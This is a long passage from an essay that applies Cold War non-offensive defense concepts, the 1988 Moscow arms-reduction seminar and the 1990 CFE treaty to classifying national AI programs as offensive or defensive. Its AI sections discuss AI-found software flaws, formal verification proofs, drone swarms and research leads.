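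His example is the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria in August 1945. He writes that the Soviets expanded their force from 40 divisions to about 100 in less than three months. He does not break down either figure, and other counts put the final force closer to 80 divisions, plus many separate brigades. Even by the lower count, the force doubled. The offensive began on August 9 along a 4,400-kilometer front and quickly overwhelmed the Kwantung Army.

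Most of the added strength came from outside the region. After Germany surrendered in May, the Soviet command sent whole armies east along the Trans-Siberian Railway, including troops who had just fought in East Prussia and Czechoslovakia. It did not have to build new tanks or train new divisions. An inspector who watched only the factories, or only the 40 divisions already in the Far East, would have missed most of the buildup until it arrived.

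The Japanese had some warning. In April Moscow had announced that it would not renew its neutrality pact with Tokyo, and Japanese observers noticed the trains going east. Their commanders still expected the attack to come later than it did. According to Glantz, the Soviets also moved sooner than planned, partly because the United States had used the atomic bomb. The Soviets could not hide the buildup completely, but concealing the date was enough to achieve surprise. A better forecast would have helped Japan little, because it had already sent many of the Kwantung Army's best units to the Pacific.

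Manchuria was a wartime operation against a country close to defeat, and in that respect it is a poor guide to peacetime Europe. Moving dozens of divisions into East Germany in 1988 would have meant weeks of rail traffic visible to satellites and Western military observers. FAS quotes a US House Intelligence Committee report as saying that American intelligence could detect a large Warsaw Pact mobilization "rather promptly" in a major crisis. But NATO would have had much less time to respond if Soviet forces had needed only a small reinforcement to succeed.

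### Conversion, detection and response

The Manchurian case leads to a condition about time. Suppose B starts a secret conversion on day 0. A recognizes what is happening after some time (the detection time) and then needs more time to strengthen its defenses (the response time). A is safe if its response is complete before B's attack strength overtakes A's defense:

conversion time > detection time + response time

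Warning time is the conversion time left after detection, so the condition means that warning time must be longer than response time. The same reasoning applies to any capability that a rival can build up in secret, including AI capabilities.

The conversion time that matters to A ends when B's attack could succeed, which may be before B finishes its buildup. Suppose both sides start in the fourth variant, with a defense of 120 and an attack of 20, and B's attack strength rises steadily to 140 over 90 days. It reaches 120 on day 75, and from then on B might win. A planner who used 90 days would overestimate the time available by 15 days.

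The table applies the condition to five situations, using invented numbers. A negative margin means that B has a period in which it could attack successfully.

| Situation | Conversion time | Detection time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence | 75 days | 20 days | 45 days | 10 days |
| Successful deception | 75 days | 45 days | 45 days | -15 days |
| Regular inspection | 75 days | 10 days | 45 days | 20 days |
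| Inspection and separately stored equipment | 105 days | 10 days | 45 days | 50 days |
| The same, but A's government hesitates for 30 days | 105 days | 10 days | 75 days | 20 days |

A stronger peacetime defense also gives A more time. B's attack strength grows by 4 points every three days in this example, so 10 extra points of defense add seven and a half days. If A's defense were above 140, B could not win even after completing its buildup. A government that doubts its intelligence service can therefore partly compensate with more mines and antitank weapons.

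### Whether warning can be made long enough

Stephen Flanagan, of the Pentagon's National Defense University, raised a political version of this problem in 1988. He accepted that the Soviet leadership of the time might respond well to non-offensive defense but feared what would happen if Moscow returned to its earlier behavior. Science for Peace replied that once both alliances had defensive forces, the Soviet Union would "surely" need longer to rebuild its offensive power than NATO would need to adjust its defenses.

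That reply is the time condition without figures. It is persuasive if the Soviet Union has destroyed its surplus tanks and disbanded the units that used them, because replacing the tanks, crews and commanders would take years. It is much weaker if the tanks are parked out of sight. FAS warned that a withdrawal would mean little if the tanks stopped just inside the Soviet Union and could soon return to the front. The Manchurian buildup was fast because the divisions already existed.

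Governments that will not destroy their equipment can still make it slower to use. Møller describes proposals to store ammunition away from weapons, or to keep troops apart from their vehicles. Either measure adds a step that takes time and may be noticed by inspectors. He also describes zones near the border that would be closed to tanks. A tank inside such a zone would be an unmistakable sign of invasion, so the other side could begin to mobilize at once, although the zone itself would not stop the invasion. In Jervis's terms, the two sides would have agreed on a visible difference between attack and defense, even if the weapons themselves could be used for either.

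These arrangements can become dangerous in a crisis. If a government keeps its most powerful units far behind the border and brings them forward for defense, its opponent may think an attack is coming. Møller concludes that it may sometimes be safer to keep units capable of attack close to their planned fighting positions and plainly defensive ones in the rear. This conflicts with the usual wish to move tanks away from the border, and it would shorten the warning of a real attack. It is probably better to plan responses that cannot threaten anyone. If A reacts to a suspicious movement by laying mines and calling up antitank units, a false alarm wastes money and causes some public worry. Assembling tank divisions instead would give B good reason to do the same, and both sides might then leave the fourth variant because of a mistake.

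Inspection can speed up detection, but it cannot make a government act. Kipp expected that surprise and the ordinary confusion of military operations would have slowed NATO's response to a conventional attack while speeding up its decisions about nuclear weapons. More recently, Ukraine's government was slow to act before Russia invaded in 2022. In the preceding months, Russia massed well over 100,000 troops near the border and described their activities as exercises. American intelligence recognized the danger early, and Washington warned of it publicly. Ukraine's leaders doubted that a full-scale invasion was coming and worried about panic and economic damage, and they ordered general mobilization only on February 24, the day Russia attacked.

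## The cuts and inspections proposed, and what happened to them

Moving two armies from one variant to the next would have taken years of cuts that each side could check. In September 1988, three months after the article on the variants appeared, American and Soviet specialists spent a week in Moscow discussing how to do it. New talks on conventional forces were due to open in Vienna the following spring. The Soviet hosts came mainly from IMEMO, the institute whose journal had published Kokoshin and Larionov, and the Americans came from a private research group and its allies in the arms control community. *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe*, an account of the meeting published in January 1989, describes two detailed plans.

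### Dean's plan and Kishilov's plan

Jonathan Dean had led the American delegation at an earlier round of talks, which got stuck in arguments over how many troops each side had. He now wanted to halve the two alliances' offensive weapons and military personnel between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains over ten years. Nikolai Kishilov, who headed IMEMO's section on conventional arms, presented an unofficial plan that the institute had published in its 1987 yearbook. The plan divided the same area, plus some forces based in the United States, into three zones, with the deepest cuts in the middle of Europe.

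| | Dean | Kishilov |
|---|---|---|
| Border strip without offensive weapons | 50 km into West Germany, 100 km into East Germany | 100 km on each side, and 150 km for tactical nuclear weapons |
| First area for cuts | West Germany, France, the Low Countries and Denmark; East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the western Soviet Union | The same, without France and the western Soviet Union |
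| Cuts there | Weapons to 10% below the weaker side's level, then another 10% every two years | Weapons to 50% below the weaker side's level, combat-ready units to 40% below |
| Cuts farther out | The same schedule, starting later | Second zone: weapons 30%, units 25%. Third zone: weapons 15%, units 10% |
| Order | Border strip first, then weapons, then personnel | Border strip and all cuts together, with personnel early |
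| Inspections | 400 to 500 per alliance per year in the first phase | No figure in the seminar report |

Dean and Kishilov both measured the cuts from the weaker side's level, so the stronger side would give up far more. Suppose NATO has 16,000 tanks and the Warsaw Pact 40,000, roughly what NATO's estimates implied. Dean's first step would limit each side to 14,400, so the Pact would give up 25,600 tanks and NATO 1,600. Each side would then give up another 1,600 at each step, reaching 8,000 at the fifth. Kishilov's formula for the inner zone would bring each side to 8,000 in a single phase, but his cuts over Europe as a whole were smaller than Dean's.

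The plans would also have changed the mix of weapons in each army. Dean's list of weapons to cut included tanks, artillery, armored fighting vehicles, armed helicopters, combat aircraft and tactical missiles, and Kishilov's was similar. Neither list included mines or antitank missiles, so the cuts would have reduced each army's ability to attack more than its ability to defend. The lists still didn't precisely separate offensive from defensive weapons, since artillery and armored vehicles are useful to a defender too.

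Dean's inspection quota amounts to more than one visit a day to each alliance. He also wanted flights over military units, sensors at storage sites, and permanent observers at ports, airfields, border crossings and division headquarters. The two sides would first tell each other where their forces were, down to the battalion. Most participants thought the system would work, and one Soviet participant pointed out that inspection would give officers work after their units had gone. The Americans warned that some Western governments might be less willing than Eastern ones to let inspectors in.

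### Three stages, and why the order mattered

Later that week, some of the Americans met military advisers to the Communist Party's Central Committee. One Soviet official proposed three stages. The alliances would first remove the imbalances between them and make substantial cuts on both sides. They would then reduce what was left to about half of current levels, and finally keep cutting until neither had much ability to attack.

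He did not link these stages to the four variants, but the match can be inferred. After the first stage, two roughly equal armies would still have their tank divisions, so they would be in the first variant, or in the second if they had also prepared to defend. The second stage could bring them to the third variant if they cut the means of a long advance more deeply than everything else. If they halved all their forces equally, they would be in the second variant with smaller armies. The third stage leads to the fourth variant, in which only local attacks are possible.

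Another Soviet participant proposed a zone in which each armored or mechanized division would give up several tank battalions, and from which both sides would withdraw bridging equipment, ammunition, fuel and spare parts. This proposal would have suited the second stage well.

The order of the stages mattered because each alliance could be worse off partway through. If both had first cut by the same percentage, the Pact would have kept its lead in tanks while NATO's line became thinner. Some Western strategists argued that NATO's ground forces were already no larger than needed to cover the border. NATO therefore wanted to reduce the imbalances first and give up very little. Under a West German draft, the Pact would have removed 25,000 tanks and NATO 800.

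Soviet officials objected to that and insisted that both alliances begin cuts at once. At a second Moscow conference in October, they said that the West had to make real reductions to justify the Pact's larger ones. Their point was politically reasonable, because a Soviet leader who traded 25,000 tanks for 800 would have had trouble with his own generals. The Soviet officials also offered a different trade, of 20,000 Pact tanks for 1,400 NATO strike aircraft.

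Starting with a border strip was politically easier but achieved less. One Soviet participant calculated that a strip 150 kilometers deep on the eastern side would mean an almost complete Soviet withdrawal from East Germany and would give NATO only 24 more hours of warning, which is little help to a defender that needs weeks to respond. Many participants regarded the strip mainly as a way to build trust.

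The two sides also disagreed about how long a period to worry about. Randall Forsberg, who led the American delegation, said many people in the West feared that the Pact could mobilize faster than NATO during the first 50 days. Several Soviet analysts answered that nobody would start a war that took more than a few weeks to win, and IMEMO's computer models of stability covered only the first two weeks of fighting. This was a weak point in the Soviet analysis, because the models left out everything an aggressor does before the fighting starts. The secret buildup in Manchuria in 1945 had taken almost three months.

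Many participants wanted to destroy the equipment removed from a zone so that it could not return in a crisis. But factories inside the zones would keep making tanks for use elsewhere, and a government could divert those tanks at short notice. The seminar considered having each government report its production, store new weapons near the factory under guard, and declare where each one was going.

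### Aircraft, ships and nuclear weapons

The variants were about armies, and the scheme became much harder to apply once negotiators considered other forces. Soviet officials estimated that NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft than the Pact. The Americans replied that this lead disappeared if one counted Soviet interceptors, the fighters that shoot down other aircraft. Some Soviet analysts called interceptors defensive and wanted to leave them out. Others pointed out that interceptors can escort bombers and that some can be refitted to attack ground targets. Helicopters raised the same question, because they are good at destroying both attacking and defending tanks.

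As a compromise, Dean proposed counting every aircraft meant for a European war, including Soviet interceptors and some planes based in America. NATO would then keep a few extra to make up for the Pact's stronger air defenses and the distance across the Atlantic.

Navies were an even more awkward subject. The Soviets wanted limits on naval aircraft and ship-launched cruise missiles, which could hit targets far inland. The West was strong in both, and the American delegation made clear that NATO did not want to discuss them. The participants mostly agreed to leave ships to separate talks. But Soviet generals asked to give up their tank armies would still have had to plan for attacks from the sea.

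Several Soviets called short-range nuclear weapons the most dangerous offensive element in Europe, and one said that there could be no "nonprovocative defense" without removing them. The Americans answered that NATO would not remove more of them until the balance on the ground improved. Dean tried to get around this deadlock by proposing separate US-Soviet talks, with a ceiling of 300 tactical missiles for each side. That would have let the army cuts begin, but both alliances would still have had many weapons able to strike deep into the other's territory in the later stages.

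### The General Staff's objection

The Soviet General Staff shared Yazov's objection that an army cannot finish a war by defending. In *The Current State of Soviet Military Doctrine*, its chief, Akhromeyev (1988), made this case to Polish officers in April, two months before the article on the variants. He accepted that a war would open with a large defensive operation and said that Soviet forces would spend half of that year's training on defense. But he argued that the army also had to be able to launch a counteroffensive within weeks, rather than the half year it had taken in 1941. He thought this counteroffensive would probably end at the frontier, as in the third variant, but he also wanted it to allow "further operations appropriate to the given situation," which sounds more like the second.

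One of the civilian analysts' two answers came from history. In his January 1988 article, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *World Economy & International Relations* (1988), Kokoshin recalled that Barclay de Tolly and Kutuzov defeated Napoleon in 1812 by strategic defense, against the wishes of Tsar Alexander I and most Russian generals, who wanted a decisive battle near the border. The campaign is a good example of a defense that ruined an invading army. But Alexander then overruled Kutuzov, who was reluctant to carry the war beyond the frontier, and Russian troops entered Paris in 1814.

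The other answer was political. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989) recounts how Vitaly Zhurkin and two colleagues defended the large troop cuts that Nikita Khrushchev had made on his own initiative in the late 1950s. They argued that the cuts had not harmed Soviet security, because the accompanying peace campaign made it hard for the West to increase its military pressure. They added that new cuts might lead Western governments to make some of their own. General Ivan Tretyak, the air defense commander, replied publicly that Khrushchev's cuts had been a "rash" step that did terrible damage.

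Zhurkin was writing about how to prevent a war and Akhromeyev about how to win one, so they were partly addressing different questions. The best reply to Akhromeyev is in his own lecture, where he told the Poles that both sides in a conventional war would constantly have to adjust their aims to keep it from turning nuclear. If so, the complete destruction of NATO's army was about the most dangerous aim a Soviet commander could have chosen.

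### The cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, without waiting for the Vienna talks, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, disband them, and reduce its forces in those countries by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, the total cut would be 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

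Gelman thinks the main reason for the cuts was economic. The Soviet leadership faced a growing budget deficit and a severe shortage of consumer goods, and it regarded goodwill in the West as a useful byproduct. He also found signs that the General Staff had resisted until the end. Akhromeyev left his post as its chief at the time of the speech, and the staff finished its plan for the withdrawals only in mid-May 1989.

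A US congressional delegation went to see the results that August. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989), about half of the tanks due to leave Eastern Europe had gone, but the divisions had not left intact. A Soviet tank division had three tank regiments and one motorized infantry regiment. Before a division left, the army exchanged its infantry regiment for a tank regiment from a division that was staying. Each departure therefore removed about 375 tanks instead of 320, while the infantry's armored vehicles and many antitank weapons stayed.

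The army was also replacing a tank regiment with motorized infantry in each of the 24 divisions that stayed. This change made the divisions better at holding ground, but Edward Warner of the RAND Corporation told the committee that they would be equally capable of attack and defense. He estimated that the total combat power of Soviet ground forces in Eastern Europe would fall by 20 to 25 percent. The House Armed Services Committee put the loss of offensive capability at about 30 percent. Another specialist, Phillip Karber, expected NATO to gain perhaps five to ten days of warning before a fully mobilized attack.

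That was a real improvement, and an attack with little or no warning would have become very risky for the Pact. But it was easier to reverse than Gorbachev's promises suggested. In January 1989 he had said half of the 10,000 tanks would be destroyed and the rest converted to civilian use. Nine months later, the committee saw no sign of destruction on that scale, and some tanks seemed to be going to other units or into storage. The British government was also cautious. In July 1989 the defense minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the Pact would keep a significant advantage in the weapons needed for deep conventional attacks (Hansard, 1989).

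At the General Staff's academy in Moscow, the Americans watched an exercise that followed the third variant almost exactly. The imaginary enemy broke through and advanced 75 kilometers. A Soviet tank army then struck from the flank, surrounded the leading enemy troops and restored the prewar border. The briefing officer said there were no plans for ground forces to go farther. The Americans were unconvinced, since the tank army could presumably have continued across the border.

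### The treaty of 1990

The Vienna talks opened in March 1989. The administration of President George H. W. Bush proposed reducing both alliances to equal and much lower levels, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. During the talks, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. East Germany had ceased to exist by the time 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on November 19, 1990.

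The treaty allowed each group of states 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. No country could have more than about two thirds of its group's tanks. The treaty also set lower caps for zones within the area and provided for regular data exchanges and short-notice inspections. Much of this resembles what Dean and Kishilov had discussed in Moscow. The treaty did not cover ships or nuclear weapons, and a separate pledge covered land-based naval aircraft.

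Before the signing, the Soviet army took advantage of the treaty's boundaries by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred several army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment did not count. After Western protests, the Soviet government agreed in June 1991 to count the naval units' weapons and to destroy or convert some of those beyond the Urals. By the end of 1995, the treaty's members had eliminated more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors had watched much of the work.

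The Warsaw Pact's members dissolved its military organization in March 1991 and the alliance itself in July, and the Soviet Union broke up in December. The last Russian troops left Germany in August 1994. The withdrawals took place under agreements with the host governments, since the treaty limited weapons but did not require any army to leave.

### Kokoshin in government

Kokoshin, a rare civilian among generals, became Russia's first deputy defense minister in 1992 and oversaw weapons and the defense industry. In 1997 President Boris Yeltsin put him in charge of the Defense Council and a new military inspectorate, and in March 1998 made him secretary of the Security Council. Yeltsin dismissed him that September, a few weeks after Russia's financial crash.

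In office, Kokoshin faced an army that could not pay its officers or buy new equipment and that fought badly in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996. He and Larionov had hoped that a stable conventional balance would reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, but the army's weakness made Russia more reliant on them. In November 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first because it doubted its conventional forces, as NATO had during the Cold War.

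### Which variant Europe reached

On paper, the 1990 treaty completed only the first of the Soviet official's three stages. It made the two groups equal, at 20,000 tanks each, but that was enough to equip more than 60 Soviet tank divisions, so both groups could have stayed in the second variant without breaking any limit.

In practice Europe went further, but unevenly. By the mid-1990s Russia could not have launched a large-scale attack westward, so weakness had brought it close to the fourth variant. NATO's members had cut their armies well below the treaty limits, and American forces in Europe had fallen from more than 300,000 to about 100,000, but the alliance kept the ability to attack. In the month the treaty was signed, the US Army began moving an armored corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia, and in February 1991 that corps led the main ground attack on Iraq's army. Neither alliance could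 any longer have launched the surprise offensive that people had feared in 1987, but the two sides never reached the fourth variant together.

The political collapse of one side explains most of this. The Soviet threat to West Germany ended when Moscow's allies changed governments and asked its troops to leave, which no negotiator in Moscow in 1988 had planned for. The collapse does not explain the cuts of December 1988, which came before it, but those cuts removed perhaps a third of the offensive power in Eastern Europe and were made more because of the Soviet budget than because of any theory of stability. The ideas behind the ladder affected how the armies shrank more than why. Because of equal ceilings, agreed categories and inspections, governments destroyed many of the weapons instead of just moving them, and could see one another doing it.

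The treaty was written for a balance between two blocs and remained in force after that balance ended. In 1999 its members signed a revised version that set limits for each country instead of each bloc, but NATO governments would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, which ended inspections on its territory under the treaty. It formally withdrew on November 7, 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

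By then Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for more than 20 months. The treaty had allowed it about 6,400 tanks west of the Urals, and the force that invaded in February 2022 had far fewer. Negotiators had set the limits to prevent a war between two alliances, but a Russian army small enough to pose little danger to NATO as a whole could still invade a neighbor outside the alliance.

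## What counts as attack and defense in a national AI program

The 1990 treaty could limit tanks because inspectors could recognize them. A ladder of postures for national AI programs would need categories nearly as clear. A national AI program is the AI development that a state runs, funds or can direct, including work at private laboratories under its jurisdiction. Such a program can threaten another state in at least three ways: through cyber operations, autonomous weapons and military planning, or a lead in AI research that could become decisive.

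The antitank guns at Kursk greatly strengthened the Red Army's defense but added little to its ability to invade. To count as defensive, an AI capability must likewise greatly strengthen a country's defense while adding little to its ability to attack, and a rival must be able to see that it does.

### Finding software flaws and repairing them

Many cyberattacks begin with a software flaw. If the software's maker and users don't know about the flaw, it is called a zero day. Once the maker finds the flaw, it can send out an update, called a patch, to repair it.

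AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the issues in 25 projects, and that the findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

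A list of software flaws can be used to repair the software or to attack it. The search for flaws looks the same in both cases, so an observer has to watch what the finder does with the results. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use in its own operations, and warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Reporting flaws to the software's maker is a visible defensive act, but a government can report 90 flaws and keep 10 without outsiders knowing how many it kept.

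Patches also help attackers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models to work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs. This puts anyone who has not installed the patch in more danger, so defenders hurry, and hurried patches can break things. After AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, the rush to repair them caused some outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed that patching for an NSA network failure on November 17. There is weaker evidence that patching caused the other outages that month, which officials said were unconnected.

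Security specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos of New York University told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. In The Straits Times, Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, called AI a "more valuable friend" to defenders and said companies can now find ten times more vulnerabilities. Both could be right if defenders find flaws faster than they can safely repair them. But defenders may not have to repair every flaw at once. Of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, about 1.4 percent.

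Defenders can also prepare to recover quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a defender who divides money between finding flaws and responding faster to attacks. When attacks are very cheap, the defender in the model does best by putting all the extra money into response. This cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with spending on discovery alone. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender does best by funding both.

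The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they are relevant to telling defense from attack. Being able to isolate an infected network and restore it from backups does not help a team break into anyone else's network. If AI keeps making attacks cheaper, these recovery measures may be both the first defense worth buying and the one that worries a rival least.

### Proofs of software safety

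In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published a defense that does not depend on finding flaws before the attacker does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs reuse. Unlike a test, which tries a program on many inputs, a formal proof covers every input of a given kind.

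The project started from existing tests that feed programs random data to make them crash. Software converted each test into a mathematical statement, and Claude had to prove that no input up to a set size could cause a memory error. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof. A separate program checks every line, so a rival government with a copy of the proof could run the checker itself without having to trust Anthropic.

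This is about as close to an antitank gun as current AI gets. A finished proof rules out a class of attacks on a program and contains no instructions for attacking another. Both sides can use the repaired libraries because they are open source. That matters because a defense that only one side has can make it safer for that side to attack, much as Germany's western fortifications threatened France's allies in 1936.

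The work of producing the proofs is more useful to an attacker than the proofs themselves. Claude could not prove that faulty code was safe, and its attempts exposed hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, including a dangerous one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Anthropic had them repaired. An intelligence agency could run the same process in secret to find errors, then leave them unrepaired and never publish a proof.

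The proofs also cover only some of what can go wrong. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most servers use other kinds, and they rule out memory errors only in the test programs built from each library. A program without memory errors can still let the wrong person read a file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such mistakes break a program's unwritten rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but writes that verified systems can still have bugs, and that the "verified" label alone does not give him confidence in a system. So proofs can block one way into a network, but an attacker may find another or trick an employee into giving them access.

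### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Even if attack and defense use the same AI, adding more of it might favor one side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, when both sides increase their investment together, the increase first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Their model of software flaws is simple enough to work through. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so for A and D up to N:

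expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains from every increase. Past the halfway point, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

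The same thing happens in their model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, no more than one unit of troops can usefully fight at any of them, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. If each army has two units, the defender has to spread them out at 0.2 units per place. The attacker sends one unit to each of two places, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each army has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every place and nothing gets through. This is consistent with what Biddle found in older military theory about thinly held fronts.

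Equal cuts in AI can help the attacker. If both sides in the table can find 90 flaws and an agreement halves that to 45, the attacker's expected zero days rise from 9 to almost 25. A limit on AI models or computing power could therefore do harm if it weakened the defender just as it was fixing its last flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep helping the attacker in the case of missiles, so they do not claim that defense always wins in the end. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. Then 10 missiles score 5 hits on average, and 100 score 50. The defender can hardly solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

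Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument makes more precise Kokoshin's point that the number of machine guns mattered as well as their design. They treat changes in the weapons themselves separately. They think AI might bring one such change, because automated tools on both sides may tend to find the same flaws. This would favor the defender, who could repair the flaws the attacker is likely to find.

Later work gives reasons why defenders may not reach the safe end of the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes organizations pay for defense, and many that lag behind may not. Slow repair has the same effect. If the attacker in the example finds all 100 flaws but the defender can safely patch only 40, the attacker has 60 zero days, however many flaws the defender knows about. Microsoft's 1,200 repairs in a month are encouraging, but they don't show where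 on the curve the world is now, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how many new ones programmers and AI are adding.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker with how much one more helps the defender. Once both sides have invested, the attacker's AI also makes the defender's existing AI less effective. This effect grows with the amount the defender has already invested, so a large defense may need constant renewal just to keep its value.

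How far the balance moves also matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which Dafoe co-authored, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a strong defensive advantage is best, since the states can keep the peace with few arms. But a moderate offensive advantage is worse than an extreme one, because states have to arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still occur are large. If that is right, a reform that moved two rivals only part of the way toward defense could leave them worse off than before.

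*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that assessing which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the goal either way is to push it further toward defense. That is sensible advice for a company or a single government. But measurement is harder to avoid for two rivals who want to promise each other a defensive posture, since each would need some way to judge whether the other had kept its promise.

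### Autonomous weapons and military planning

Weapons are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than software is, because they have a range, a payload and a place where they are based. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a human order, but it reaches only a couple of kilometers. The Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities can carry a warhead more than 1,000 kilometers. The interceptor drones that Ukraine uses to bring them down fly far shorter distances. Someone could use an interceptor against a truck, but a drone with a range of 30 kilometers is a threat only on the tactical scale, a distinction Kokoshin and Larionov would have recognized.

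Large drone swarms would make this less clear. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones, unlike interceptor missiles, might eventually fill the airspace around a target, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. A defender might then need thousands of drones. If they could also reach the enemy's bases, they could be used to attack, like a tank army that its owner calls a reserve. The control software might be the same for attack and defense, so a limit would have to apply to the drones' range and numbers.

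Diplomats have been working with a different category, lethal autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, states meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's members decide by consensus.

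These talks are about how much control a human keeps over a weapon, which has little to do with whether the weapon is used for attack or defense. The Phalanx gun can fire on its own and protects a ship, while a bomber with a human crew can destroy a city. Rules on human control may be worth having for legal and moral reasons, and they might prevent some accidents, but they would not help a government judge whether its neighbor could invade.

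The Pentagon's organization does not separate attack from defense either. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top headquarters that direct American operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command is due to start up in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and two months after the announcement an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Putting related weapons under one command makes ordinary administrative sense and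 is poor evidence of aggressive plans. But a foreign analyst could learn little about the American posture from the organization chart, and would have to look at what the command buys and where it puts it.

Planning software is the hardest military case to classify. At Kursk, the Soviet command had to work out where the Germans would attack and move reserves there in time. An AI system that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and supply reports could do that for a defender, but it could just as easily find the weak point in someone else's line. The software would look the same from outside in either case. But its danger depends on the forces it directs. An army with no bridging equipment and few tanks cannot invade much, however good its plans are, so a ladder might reasonably leave out planning software and count the forces.

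### A lead in AI research

A research lead threatens a rival because it might grow. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, a state a few months ahead could pull further ahead, and then get better cyber tools, weapons and plans all at once. Its rival might fear that no defense built today would still work in two years.

The rival's obvious response is to speed up its own research, but that poses the same threat in return. Protecting models from theft is more clearly defensive because it keeps a rival from catching up by copying them and gives the owner no new means of attack. However, tight security also hides what the owner is doing.

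A leading state can also use its lead for defense, with its best models repairing software or preparing medical treatments before weaker models with dangerous abilities spread. Other governments could see much of this work, and would benefit if the leader shared the results. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a better model will not always be enough. For instance, even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. And when models near the limit of possible performance in a field, the leader may have little or no advantage left to use for defense.

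All this does more to protect against criminals and smaller states than to reassure the main rival, because a government that has just used its best model to repair the world's web servers still has the model and could use it to attack.

### Whether general-purpose models erase the difference

The case for giving up the distinction starts from that last fact. A government has to rebuild a tank to turn it into something else, but it can use the same AI model to repair code and to break into a power company. Developers could not simply train out the dangerous skill, because a model that cannot work out how a program fails will be bad at repairing it. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive forces would look the same, and even peaceful states would have to judge each other by the most harmful use of their best models.

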